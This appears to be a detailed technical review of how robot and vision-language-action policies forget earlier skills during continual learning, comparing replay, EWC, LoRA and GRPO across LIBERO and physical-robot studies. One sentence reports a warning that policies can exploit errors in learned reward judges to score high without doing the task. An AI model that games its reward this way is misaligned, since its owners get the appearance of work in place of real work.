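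Under the benchmark's rules, a method loses access to the full data from earlier tasks but may store some of it. It is unclear how much the original experiments stored. The appendix to the LIBERO paper gives a limit of 1,000 trajectories (whole demonstrations), twice as many as the ten tasks contain. Huihan Liu and colleagues, who say they follow the same setting, keep 1,000 individual timesteps per task. The 2023 and 2026 replay results can therefore be compared only loosely.

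### Small policies in 2023

Bo Liu and colleagues compared plain sequential fine-tuning with experience replay, EWC and PackNet, which freezes the most important weights after each task and trains later tasks on the rest. The averages below cover Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10 for their best all-round network. Forward transfer is the mean success rate at regular points during a task's training. The last column extends that average over all later checkpoints, so it reflects both learning and retention.

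| Method | Forward transfer | NBT | Success over the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Experience replay | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| EWC | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| PackNet | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Sequential fine-tuning learned new tasks best but afterwards lost nearly all of its performance on them. Every method for reducing forgetting slowed the learning of new tasks, which Bo Liu and colleagues found surprising. PackNet forgot least, but it gives each task only part of the network, and its forward transfer on the long tasks of LIBERO-10 was only 0.22.

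EWC did worse than sequential fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting. Its NBT looks better mainly because it learned so little that it had little to forget. On LIBERO-10, its NBT of 0.22 was even better than replay's 0.32, but its forward transfer was only 0.13. The error on the recorded demonstrations did not reveal this poor performance. EWC sometimes had the lowest error of the three protective methods and still failed at the tasks, while replay could have the highest error and succeed more often. This would be expected if small errors compound during an attempt, and it is a good reason to distrust any claim about retained skills that relies on training loss.

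### Large policies with stored data

In 2026, Huihan Liu and colleagues ran the same four suites with two VLAs of about 3 billion parameters each, Physical Intelligence's Pi0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. For comparison, they trained three small policies from scratch, except for a pretrained text encoder. Two of these, BC-Transformer and BC-ViT, differ in how they process images. The third, BC-Diffusion Policy, produces a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one.

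After each task, the store received 10, 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen moments from that task's demonstrations, about 0.2%, 2% or 20% of the data. Each moment pairs what the robot sensed with the action the demonstrator took. A LIBERO demonstration has very roughly 100 moments, so at 2% the store gained about one demonstration's worth per task, drawn from across the full set. Stored moments made up half of the training data for each new task, whatever the size of the store.

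The table gives averages over the four suites.

| Policy | Success when learned (20% store) | NBT, 20% store | NBT, 2% store | NBT, 0.2% store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.768 | −0.016 | 0.145 | 0.570 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.919 | 0.027 | 0.269 | 0.752 |
| BC-Diffusion Policy | 0.696 | 0.127 | 0.537 | 0.720 |
| BC-Transformer | 0.585 | 0.245 | 0.443 | 0.617 |
| BC-ViT | 0.508 | 0.193 | 0.446 | 0.535 |

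With the 20% store, the large policies learned more than the small ones and retained nearly all of what they learned. Ruiz and colleagues found the same result in a separate replication. They trained Pi0 with the same store and the same equal mix of old and new data, and measured an NBT of 0.026 on Spatial, −0.005 on Object, −0.017 on Goal and −0.036 on LIBERO-10. One task accounted for the loss on Spatial.

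With the 2% store, the large policies still have a clear advantage, but they do forget. Of the eight combinations of large policy and suite, only Pi0 on LIBERO-Object (NBT 0.043, standard deviation 0.072) comes close to the "near-zero" forgetting that the project page for *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* describes even with small stores. GR00T lost 12 points on Object, where every task is to put a grocery item in a basket, and 53 points on the much more varied LIBERO-10. An owner whose tasks have little in common should probably plan for a larger store than the averages suggest.

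At 0.2%, GR00T has a worse NBT than BC-Transformer, partly because its original success rate was higher. Huihan Liu and colleagues point out that on LIBERO-10, all five policies lost almost all of their original success rates.

The training settings may explain why ten moments are too few. Pi0 trained for 10,000 steps per task on batches of eight moments, four of them old on average, so it drew about 40,000 old moments from the store while learning the second task. It trained on each old moment about 4,000 times when the store held ten, compared with about 40 times when it held 1,000. A network of this size can easily memorise the right movement for ten images without keeping the skill that connects them.

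Differences in fine-tuning complicate the comparison between large and small policies. Fine-tuning updated nearly all of the small policies' weights. GR00T's image and language parts were frozen, so only the part that produces movements could change. In Pi0, low-rank adaptation limited the changes to the language and movement parts, and the learning rate was a quarter of that used for the other policies. These restrictions could explain some of the apparent benefit of size and pretraining, but they were not enough to prevent forgetting by themselves, since both large policies forgot heavily without the store.

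### Large policies without stored data

Huihan Liu and colleagues also trained the two VLAs on new data alone, with and without EWC, on two of the suites.

| Policy and method | Object: success when learned | Object: NBT | LIBERO-10: success when learned | LIBERO-10: NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, sequential | 0.910 | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.562 |
| Pi0, EWC | 0.910 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.543 |
| Pi0, 20% replay | 0.898 | −0.007 | 0.586 | −0.070 |
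| GR00T, sequential | 0.964 | 0.752 | 0.852 | 0.758 |
| GR00T, EWC | 0.826 | 0.766 | 0.816 | 0.728 |
| GR00T, 20% replay | 0.962 | 0.004 | 0.836 | 0.082 |

Under sequential fine-tuning, the large policies had an NBT between 0.56 and 0.76. The small network that Bo Liu and colleagues trained in 2023 had an NBT of 0.76 on Object and 0.63 on LIBERO-10. The two studies differ in too many details for an exact comparison, but I see no sign in these results that 3 billion parameters and extensive pretraining alone protect a skill. Pretrained VLAs need surprisingly little old data to avoid forgetting, which is a more exact description than "surprisingly resistant to forgetting", the phrase in the 2026 paper's title.

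A very small store is still not enough to prevent forgetting. For GR00T on LIBERO-Object, NBT was 0.750 with the 0.2% store and 0.752 with no store at all. Pi0 benefited more from storing ten moments per task, which lowered its NBT on the same suite from 0.70 to 0.51.

EWC helped noticeably in only one of four cases, Pi0 on Object, and even there the policy lost 61 points. For GR00T on Object, EWC did not reduce forgetting at all, and the policy learned the new tasks less well. EWC had already performed poorly in the 2023 experiments, and it still did with pretrained policies.

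Sequential fine-tuning learned new tasks better than replay did in all four comparisons, by at most 2 points in three of them and by 6 points for Pi0 on LIBERO-10. This is a weaker form of another 2023 finding. Huihan Liu and colleagues conclude that pretraining avoids the trade-off between keeping old skills and learning new ones. "Nearly avoids" would fit these figures better, though scoring a few points lower on new tasks is hardly a reason to go without replay.

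Artificial recordings of earlier tasks can replace the original data in replay. In *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026), a policy first learns a base set of LIBERO tasks and then four more, one at a time, while rehearsing such recordings. This more than halved NBT on several suites compared with sequential fine-tuning. All of these results are for policies that imitate demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues trained a VLA on LIBERO tasks by reinforcement learning, it forgot little even without replay.

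A policy can retain part of an old skill even when it scores low on that task after sequential fine-tuning. Pi0 relearned its lost tasks in about a tenth of the original training time or less. A deployed robot will still perform the task poorly until somebody notices the loss and retrains the policy.

### What pretraining contributes

In 2023, Bo Liu and colleagues found that pretraining networks on the demonstrations of LIBERO-90 before the ten tasks of LIBERO-10 could lower performance compared with starting from scratch. The pretraining itself may have been the problem, because their three kinds of network performed poorly when trained on many tasks at once. On nine LIBERO-90 tasks that involve putting groceries into a basket, none of the networks succeeded in more than 5% of attempts. Three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks also involve groceries and a basket.

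VLAs have had far more pretraining. To find out which part of it matters, Huihan Liu and colleagues trained three versions of Pi0 that differ only in their starting weights. One started from weights pretrained on images, text and robot recordings, another from weights pretrained on images and text alone, and the third from random weights. The results below are averages over Spatial, Object and Goal with the 20% store.

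| Starting point | Success when learned | NBT |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and robot data | 0.863 | −0.032 |
| Images and text | 0.899 | 0.016 |
| From scratch | 0.655 | −0.039 |
| BC-Transformer, for comparison | 0.678 | 0.191 |

Either kind of pretraining raised success by more than 20 points, but the version trained from scratch has the best NBT in the table. Huihan Liu and colleagues add a second measure, the sum of success rates over all tasks, to catch policies that forget little because they learned little. This sum rose steadily for the pretrained versions as they went through the sequence, but often rose more slowly for the version trained from scratch.

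Poor learning can't fully explain the low NBT of the Pi0 version trained from scratch. That version succeeded in 66% of attempts, so it could have lost up to 66 points, but it lost none on average. BC-Transformer learned about as much and lost 19 points. Network size may account for part of the difference. In a further test with networks trained from scratch, NBT fell from 0.110 for the smallest network (under 20 million parameters) to −0.052 for the largest (about 650 million). Huihan Liu and colleagues give no success rates for these networks and call the test an initial investigation.

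Extra training could also be part of the explanation. If 10,000 steps are not enough for an untrained network to fully learn a task, the stored data let it keep training on that task while it learns the next ones. On LIBERO-Spatial, the version trained from scratch had the lowest success rate in the comparison, 53%, and its old tasks then improved by 8 points. The fully pretrained Pi0 likewise improved most on LIBERO-10, its weakest suite. Such gains count as positive backward transfer, although the new tasks may have contributed nothing to them. Continuing to train on the stored data alone for the same number of steps would show whether the old tasks improve just as much without the new ones.

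When the store is large, it is unclear whether pretraining on robot data adds anything to pretraining on images and text. The version pretrained with robot data had a lower success rate but a better NBT, and nearly all of its NBT advantage comes from LIBERO-Goal, where it scored −0.097. But in the main experiment, with nominally the same model and store, Huihan Liu and colleagues report −0.005 for Pi0 on that suite. If two runs of one setup can differ by 0.09, whether through chance or a change in the starting checkpoint, then the 0.05 gap between the two pretrained versions is weak evidence of a real difference.

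Robot data seem to matter more when the store is small. With ten stored moments per task on LIBERO-Object, all three versions forgot, but the one with robot data forgot least and later regained part of its performance on some old tasks. The method of producing movements made little difference. Pi0 normally uses flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into a movement step by step. A version that predicted the movement directly had an NBT of 0.016, compared with roughly zero for the normal version.

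### Objections to LIBERO as a test of forgetting

Zhu and colleagues, who work with physical robots, argue for three reasons that studies on LIBERO overestimate how well VLAs resist forgetting. Huihan Liu and colleagues published their preprint before these criticisms appeared, and the lay summary for their paper at the machine-learning conference ICML repeats the main claim without addressing them. Some of Liu and colleagues' results are still relevant to the criticisms.

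The first objection is that LIBERO tasks are too much alike. One arm performs them all with the same kinds of movement, and all ten instructions in LIBERO-Spatial ask for a black bowl to be put on a plate. Similarity clearly does not prevent forgetting, given the losses of 56 to 76 points without replay, but it probably makes a small replay store more effective. GR00T's much larger losses on LIBERO-10 with the 2% store support the objection, and even LIBERO-10 never changes the robot's body. However, Zhu and colleagues also found replay effective on physical arms with more varied tasks, which counts against the objection.

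They also suspect that benchmark tasks often end up in the data on which developers pretrain VLAs. A policy that seems to remember a task might then be relying on what it learned in pretraining. The version of Pi0 that started from images and text alone had not trained on any robot recordings before the sequence. It learned the tasks at least as well as the version with robot data and had an NBT of only 0.016, so overlap with robot data cannot be necessary for low forgetting with a 20% store. For the smallest store, where robot pretraining did seem to help, overlap could still explain the benefit.

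The remaining objection concerns the scale of the movements. Developers usually rescale movements so that their normal range in the training data runs from about −1 to 1, and software on the robot converts the policy network's output back to centimetres. If sideways movements in the first task reach 2 cm per step, an output of 0.5 means 1 cm. If movements in the second task reach 4 cm and a technician switches to the new scale, the same output means 2 cm, and the robot overshoots on the first task even if the network's weights have not changed.

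According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier studies avoided this problem by computing the range in advance over all tasks in the sequence. A robot's owner can't do that because the later tasks haven't been recorded yet. On their own robots, they compared three alternatives: using each task's own range for training and testing, keeping the first task's range throughout, and training with each task's own range but testing with the first task's. Keeping the first task's range worked best. This requires no data from later tasks, but the first task's movements must cover most of what comes later. LIBERO uses one arm and similar movements, so computing the range in advance seems unlikely to have made a large difference there. It also doesn't explain why replay worked and sequential fine-tuning didn't, provided both used the same range.

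A further weakness is that Huihan Liu and colleagues tested only one task order per suite. They used the same order for every policy, so the comparison between policies is fair, but another order might have given different results. They describe the order as randomised, though the groceries in LIBERO-Object run alphabetically from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. When Bo Liu and colleagues tried five orders in 2023, the results of both replay and PackNet varied, and for PackNet the differences were statistically significant. The standard deviations in the 2026 results reflect different random seeds, not different task orders. Each suite also had its own model, so no policy was trained on more than ten tasks in sequence.

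A high LIBERO score may not reflect skill at all. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and reports that success rates above 90% on the standard tests fall to zero. It attributes this to models memorising sequences of movements and the layout of the training scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports falls from 95% to below 30% after modest changes, and finds that models tend to ignore the written instruction. Bo Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023, when replacing the instructions with labels such as "Task 5" made no significant difference to performance. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) tests eight continual-learning methods with reworded instructions after every task in the sequence.

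If memorisation explains the high scores, an NBT near zero may mean only that the policy can still repeat a fixed movement in a familiar scene. The standard tests are also becoming too easy to separate good policies. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), two recent models both succeed in exactly 95% of ordinary attempts, but differ by almost 8 points when the tests include disturbances such as blurred images and delayed commands. An update could greatly reduce a high-scoring policy's margin for error, for example from a centimetre to a millimetre when grasping a bowl, without changing its score in the familiar scene. Ruiz and colleagues confirmed that Pi0 had near-zero forgetting under standard conditions, but found that its performance on old tasks collapsed when the conditions changed.

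## Simulated experiments with reinforcement learning

Experiments with small networks in 2024 suggested that reinforcement learning would erode a robot policy's old skills and, over a long enough run, its ability to learn. In 2026, however, a large pretrained policy learned five simulated tasks in a row from its own attempts and forgot almost nothing, even though it had no stored data from earlier tasks.

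### Earlier findings with small networks

Suppose the hotel's robot can already put glasses into a crate, and the hotel then buys crates with lids. Early in training, the robot never gets past the lid, so it doesn't practice placing glasses. Meanwhile, every update for the lid also changes weights that the old skill depends on. By the time the robot can lift the lid, it may no longer be able to place a glass. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found that this kind of loss is common and often severe.

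In one experiment, a simulated arm had to complete four stages in one attempt: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do the last two stages but not the first two. Under plain fine-tuning, it lost the last two skills while it was still learning the first two. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the final stage was zero, even though it still gave high probability to some of the correct movements. It later relearned the stage slowly, with a different solution, and overall it did no better than a policy trained from scratch.

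Replay largely solved the problem. Wołczyk and colleagues stored states from pretraining and penalised the policy when its output on them differed from the original policy's. The arm then completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. A similar penalty on the states the arm was currently visiting failed, because early in training the original policy had not learned how to act in those states. The researchers did not test models with more than a billion parameters, or methods such as LoRA.

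Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied loss of plasticity, where a network can no longer learn new tasks, rather than forgetting, where it does badly on old ones. They trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy method. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps, so the robot had to keep adjusting its gait. It walked well until the first change in friction and then did worse and worse.

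Performance collapsed even on a floor with constant friction. It rose for about 3 million steps before falling, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive. Penalising large weights helped, and so did continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the collapse to the random noise that such a policy adds to its movements to explore. As training shrinks the noise's standard deviation σ, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpest curvature of the loss in proportion to 1/σ², under assumptions they consider mild. If σ falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the curvature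 grows about a hundredfold, and a training step of the usual size overshoots. In their experiments, known remedies worked by indirectly affecting σ. This explanation applies to policies with adjustable noise of this type, but many VLAs instead choose from a fixed list of action codes.

### How the large policy learned

Hu and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, on three LIBERO suites (Spatial, Object and Long). In each suite, they trained it on five tasks in sequence and held out the other five for testing. They first used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations (10 for Spatial, 10 for Object and 432 for Long), which gave the policy some ability in each suite. The policy then learned only from its own attempts, 10,240 per task on Spatial and Object and 5,120 on Long. The simulator gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

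The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers also use for language models. The current policy first makes a group of eight attempts. GRPO then compares the reward $R$ of each attempt with the group's mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}.$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success therefore gets more weight when successes are rare. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group.

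The next step raises the probability of the actions in the better attempts and lowers it for the others. Let $\rho$ be an action's probability under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the policy that made the attempts. With Hu and colleagues' settings, GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\,\hat{A}\right),$$

where "clip" replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. Once an action from a successful attempt has become 28% more likely, making it more likely still brings no further gain. The same holds for an action from a failed attempt once it has become 20% less likely. The updated policy then makes new attempts, and the cycle starts again.

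The clipping limits each update, but hundreds of small updates could still move the policy far from where it began. GRPO can include a separate penalty for moving away from an earlier policy, but Hu and colleagues set it to zero. Nothing in the objective protected the old tasks. The only explicit restriction was LoRA with rank 32, which they merged into the policy's weights.

The policy must already succeed sometimes, because it learns nothing from groups in which every attempt has the same outcome. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups would contain any successes. At 57%, the starting rate on Spatial, about 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. Hu and colleagues therefore chose training tasks on which the policy's initial success rate was not close to 0% or 100%.

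### Results on three LIBERO suites

The table gives the average success rate on the five training tasks at the end of the sequence, with NBT in brackets. Both are in percentage points and averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | What it adds | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | | 56.9 | 55.6 | 83.0 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | Nothing | 81.2 (0.3) | 93.2 (1.0) | 89.8 (−2.4) |
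| EWC | Penalty on changes to important weights | 66.1 (0.7) | 82.6 (0.1) | 86.6 (0.8) |
| Expert replay | Imitation of stored demonstrations | 80.2 (0.6) | 88.8 (4.5) | 88.8 (−0.2) |
| Dark experience replay | Matching of the earlier policy's outputs on stored attempts | 73.4 (4.7) | 89.1 (0.8) | 87.6 (0.7) |
| Dynamic weight expansion | A separate adapter for each task | 79.6 (0.0) | 92.4 (0.0) | 88.4 (0.0) |
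| SLCA | Slower learning in the image and language parts | 69.9 (−0.6) | 84.1 (−1.6) | 86.9 (−1.3) |
| RETAIN | Partial merging of each update | 66.0 (2.9) | 76.6 (0.8) | 86.2 (1.6) |
| Joint training | All tasks at once | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Sequential fine-tuning, usually treated as a lower bound, had the highest final success of the seven sequential methods on every suite. EWC, SLCA and RETAIN also forgot little, but they learned much less on Spatial and Object. With so little forgetting to prevent, restricting updates reduces learning and brings hardly any benefit. Sequential fine-tuning led separate adapters by only 0.8 to 1.6 points, a difference too small to establish with three seeds. Hu and colleagues emphasise trends across benchmarks over statistical significance because the study already took about 3,600 days of computing on Nvidia A100 processors.

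The comparison with separate adapters also bears on loss of plasticity. Separate adapters start each task from the original policy, while sequential fine-tuning starts the fifth task from a policy already changed by four rounds of training. If those rounds had reduced the policy's ability to learn, sequential fine-tuning should have done worse, but it did not. However, five tasks is a short test. In an image-recognition experiment by Dohare and colleagues, networks faced thousands of tasks, and some did well on the first few before declining.

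Joint training stayed ahead of sequential fine-tuning by 4.6, 2.5 and 0.7 points. In three settings where the gap was about 5 points, Hu and colleagues doubled the number of attempts on the task with the lowest success rate, and sequential fine-tuning caught up. It therefore needed more practice to match joint training, but had not become stuck at a poor solution.

Success on the held-out tasks also rose, from 51.5% to 57.1% on Spatial, from 19.6% to 25.4% on Object and from 83% to 87% on Long. These gains suggest that a policy does not keep its trained tasks at the expense of others, at least within the same suite. But the skills transferred only partly. A policy that put the five training groceries into the basket in 93% of attempts succeeded in only 25% with five other groceries. Hu and colleagues have no firm explanation for why sequential training often beat joint training on held-out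 tasks. On Object, however, joint training was 2 points ahead.

### Other models, simulators and task orders

LIBERO tasks share the same camera position, lighting and robot base position. To test whether this explained the low forgetting, Hu and colleagues gave each task its own camera position, then its own lighting, then its own base position. Forgetting, measured by NBT, stayed between −0.5 and 0.6. These tests varied the conditions between tasks but did not change a task's conditions after the robot had learned it.

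Two further tests used other models in other simulators. Pi0 learned four kitchen tasks in RoboCasa, such as closing a drawer and pressing the button on a coffee machine. It forgot nothing on average, but its success rate rose only from 18.9% to 29.5%, so it had little new skill to forget. The original OpenVLA learned to put four different objects on a plate in ManiSkill, and its success rate rose from 51.6% to 70.9%, with an NBT of −1.0. Hu and colleagues restricted the ManiSkill objects to 40 positions and 4 rotations, and tested the policy on the same 160 arrangements used in training. With 10,240 attempts per task, the policy could practise each arrangement 64 times on average, which may partly explain the low NBT.

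Pi0 produces a movement by refining random noise, and the initial noise fully determines the result. GRPO requires the probability of each action, so Hu and colleagues added a controlled amount of noise to every refinement step. They also found that models of this type often need tighter limits on the update, such as a lower LoRA rank. They suspect that these models drift more easily when the update is less constrained, but have not investigated this systematically. Several widely used VLAs, including Pi0 and π0.5, produce movements this way, so the rank-32 recipe may not carry over to them unchanged.

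Task order made little difference. Three other orders of the Spatial tasks gave final success rates between 79.8% and 81.2% and NBTs between −0.3 and 1.6. Hu and colleagues also trained one policy on all 30 tasks in the three suites, one after another, and report that it retained its skills well.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

To find the source of this stability, Hu and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time and repeated the Spatial sequence.

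| Version | Final success | NBT | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Network of 12 million parameters | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

The supervised version started from the same policy and used 432 demonstrations. Its final success and NBT imply that the first four tasks averaged at least 91% success right after their own training, compared with about 81% across all tasks for reinforcement learning. Part of the extra forgetting may come from this extra learning, since a policy that masters a new task more fully may also have to change more. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing methods at the same level of new skill. Still, ten more points of initial success can hardly explain a loss of 79 points, or the collapse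 on held-out tasks that differ from the training tasks only in the bowl's position.

The result without LoRA is harder to interpret. By the same arithmetic, success on the first four tasks averaged at most 50% right after each was trained, below the policy's starting average of 57% across all five. Training on the earlier tasks had cut success on the later ones by about 50 points, and training on those later tasks apparently did not fully restore it. Hu and colleagues kept all other settings identical, including the learning rate, and a rate that suits two small correction matrices may be far too high for 7 billion weights. Results also varied widely across the three seeds, with a standard error of 11.8 points on the NBT. Training all the weights with a lower learning rate might have caused much less forgetting.

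Their measurements of the weight changes do not settle this question either. The effective rank in the table below is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's weights changed, and the nuclear norm measures the total size of the change.

| Version | Effective rank, mean over layers | Effective rank, spread between layers | Nuclear norm | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
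| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| All weights trained | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

LoRA with rank 512 changed the weights in about as many directions as full training did, yet caused hardly any forgetting. Hu and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to how evenly LoRA changed the layers. Full training changed some layers in many directions and others in few, which may have overwritten what the heavily changed layers had learned. But full training also changed the weights about ten times as much in total, which could explain the forgetting equally well. Repeating full training with steps small enough to match LoRA's total change would separate the two explanations.

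LoRA did not slow down learning, although it often does in supervised training. Hu and colleagues attribute this to how little information reinforcement learning provides. An attempt that ends in success or failure supplies at most one bit, so the roughly 50,000 attempts in a sequence supply at most 50,000 bits. The correction matrices hold about 100 million numbers, which is ample room. By contrast, a demonstration contains the right movement at every moment and can carry thousands of times as much information as an attempt.

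The small network also has a different design from the VLA and lacks its pretraining on images, text and many robots, so the comparison cannot show whether size, design or pretraining matters. Training on the earlier tasks also cut the small network's success on the later ones by about 63 points before it was trained on them, and NBT does not count this drop.

Hu and colleagues offer a measurement to explain the benefit of a large pretrained model. Fisher information, which EWC also uses, estimates how sensitive the old skills are to each weight. Their "Fisher energy" is the average sensitivity of the weights that the new task is changing, with the most strongly changed weights counting most:

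$$E_F(g) = \frac{\sum_d f_d\, g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2}.$$

Here $g_d$ is the new task's gradient for weight $d$, and $f_d$ is that weight's sensitivity, scaled so that the largest sensitivity in the network is 1. In the program with two weights, task A depends only on the first weight, so $f = (1, 0)$. Training on task B moves the weights along (0.8, 0.6), which gives a Fisher energy of 0.64. A task that changed only the second weight would have a Fisher energy of zero and leave task A intact.

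The large policy's Fisher energy averaged 0.02 and the small network's 0.16. This is weak evidence that updates to a large model mostly miss what it learned earlier. Each network's sensitivities are scaled by its own maximum, so a single extremely sensitive weight among 7 billion would make all the others look unimportant. Fisher energy also describes an update's direction, not its size. The same large model forgot severely under supervised training and without LoRA, so a low initial value is not enough to prevent forgetting. Measuring the Fisher energy of the large model's supervised updates would be a better test because it would hold the network constant.

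### Rewards computed from demonstrations

The hotel has no simulator of its dishwashing room, but it can record demonstrations. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Yuan Liu, Haoran Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LifeLong-RFT, which applies GRPO to such recordings. For each recorded moment, the policy proposes eight short series of movements, none of which is carried out. A formula scores each series by its similarity to what the demonstrator did next, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

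The score has three parts. Their policy, NORA-Long, writes movements as a string of codes, and the first part is the share of codes that match the demonstrator's, position by position. For the second part, software converts the codes back into movements and compares them step by step. If $d$ is the average difference in the arm's position and orientation, on a normalised scale, a step earns

$$0.8\,e^{-5d} + 0.2\,G,$$

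where $G$ is 1 if the gripper is in the right state and 0 otherwise. A step with $d = 0.1$ and the gripper correctly closed earns 0.69, and the same step with the gripper open earns 0.49. The third part is 1 if the string decodes into a valid movement at all. The total reward is 0.7 times the first part, 0.3 times the second and 0.1 times the third.

The second part of the reward was essential. In a joint-training test on LIBERO, the full reward gave 95.6% success. Success was still about 93% without the first or the third part, but fell to 4.7% without the second. One likely reason is that counting matching codes treats every wrong code alike, whether it shifts the arm by a millimetre or moves it across the table.

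For the sequential experiments, Yuan Liu and colleagues first trained the policy jointly on six tasks from a suite, with 50 demonstrations per task. They then added four tasks one at a time, with 10 demonstrations each, and replayed 5 stored demonstrations of every earlier task. The table compares LifeLong-RFT with supervised fine-tuning of the same model. NBT here averages over all later checkpoints, so these values are not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues.

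| Suite | Success when learned: supervised | Success when learned: LifeLong-RFT | NBT: supervised | NBT: LifeLong-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 84.8 | 96.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Spatial | 82.8 | 94.0 | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| Goal | 72.8 | 92.4 | 25.2 | 3.1 |
| Long | 61.0 | 74.2 | 17.3 | 12.8 |

LifeLong-RFT learned more and forgot less on every suite, so its better retention cannot be a side effect of poor learning. It still lost almost 13 points on Long. LifeLong-RFT also forgot less in a smaller test on a physical arm, which used 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as pulling a drawer open and hanging up a decorative knot. Its NBT was 6.1, compared with 18.3 for supervised fine-tuning, with each score in the test based on 20 attempts.

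It is less clear why the method works. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation of why reinforcement learning forgets less depends on the policy being free to settle on whichever solution is closest to its old behaviour. LifeLong-RFT does not allow this freedom, because its reward favours the demonstrator's movement even where another would succeed. The method also penalises moving away from a reference policy and uses a good deal of replay, with 45 stored demonstrations to 10 new ones by the tenth task. Yuan Liu and colleagues removed parts of the reward one by one, but did not remove the penalty or the replay in the sequential experiments.

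Yuan Liu and colleagues' results weaken the case that LoRA is essential. They trained all of the model's weights by reinforcement learning, and the model lost only 3.7 points on Spatial, whereas Hu and colleagues' version without LoRA lost 40.9. Replay and the penalty probably account for part of the difference. Yuan Liu and colleagues also used a learning rate 20 times lower, which may account for another part.

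### What the simulator provides

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the simulator tracks every object's position, scores each attempt without error, and puts everything back afterwards. In the hotel, a person or another program would have to judge whether the bowl was properly stacked, and someone would have to clear the table. Yuan Liu and colleagues warn that programs trained to judge attempts make mistakes that a policy can exploit to get high rewards without doing the task.

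The number of attempts is an even greater obstacle. If each attempt, including clearing up, took a minute, 10,240 attempts would take a robot a week of continuous operation for a single task. At success rates between 57% and 81%, about 1,900 to 4,400 of them would fail, and a dropped bowl can break on a physical robot but not in simulation. Hu and colleagues suggest training in simulation and transferring the result to a physical robot, or training on the robot itself, but they tested neither.

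The starting point was also favourable because the policy could already do each training task some of the time. The experiments therefore show only that practice on half-learned tasks does little harm to other skills. If the hotel's robot always failed with the glasses, GRPO would have no successes to learn from. The hotel would first have to train it on demonstrations, and the large policy lost 78.7 points under that kind of supervised training. Hu and colleagues used demonstrations only once, before the sequence began, and did not measure how that round affected the policy's earlier skills. Neither they nor Yuan Liu and colleagues tested the schedule that an owner would probably need, a round of demonstrations followed by a round of practice for every new task.

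## Experiments on physical robots

On physical robots, as in simulation, policies that learn from demonstrations lose most of their earlier skills unless training still includes some old data. A few dozen stored recordings per task can prevent nearly all of the loss. The hardware studies also showed that the scale on which a policy's outputs represent movements can cause failures that have little to do with forgetting.

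### One grasping policy, five changes

*Never Stop Learning* (Julian, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) reports the earliest of these experiments, in which a robot arm picked objects out of a bin. Its policy had learned through QT-Opt, an off-policy reinforcement learning method in which a network estimates how likely a proposed movement is to end in a successful grasp. The network trained on 580,000 recorded grasps of 1,000 different objects, and then on 28,000 more that the robot made with the latest version of the policy. The robot grasped unfamiliar test objects in 96% of attempts. It succeeded in 86% of attempts on six especially difficult objects, which most of the later tests used.

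Julian and colleagues then changed the robot or its surroundings until the policy did clearly worse. Mild changes had no effect. The policy coped with household lamps, a differently coloured surface and a gripper shifted sideways by 5 cm. They settled on five severe changes and adapted the policy to each one separately, in five steps:

1. Train the original grasping policy.
2. Let it make up to 800 grasp attempts under the changed conditions.
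3. Restart QT-Opt from the original policy's weights.
4. Train for 500,000 steps at a quarter of the original learning rate, drawing half of the examples from the new attempts and half from the original grasping data.
5. Test the new policy in at least 50 attempts.

The fourth step amounts to experience replay with a buffer that keeps all the data. The table shows success rates (%) by number of new grasps. A hundred grasps took about an hour.

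| Change | Before | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
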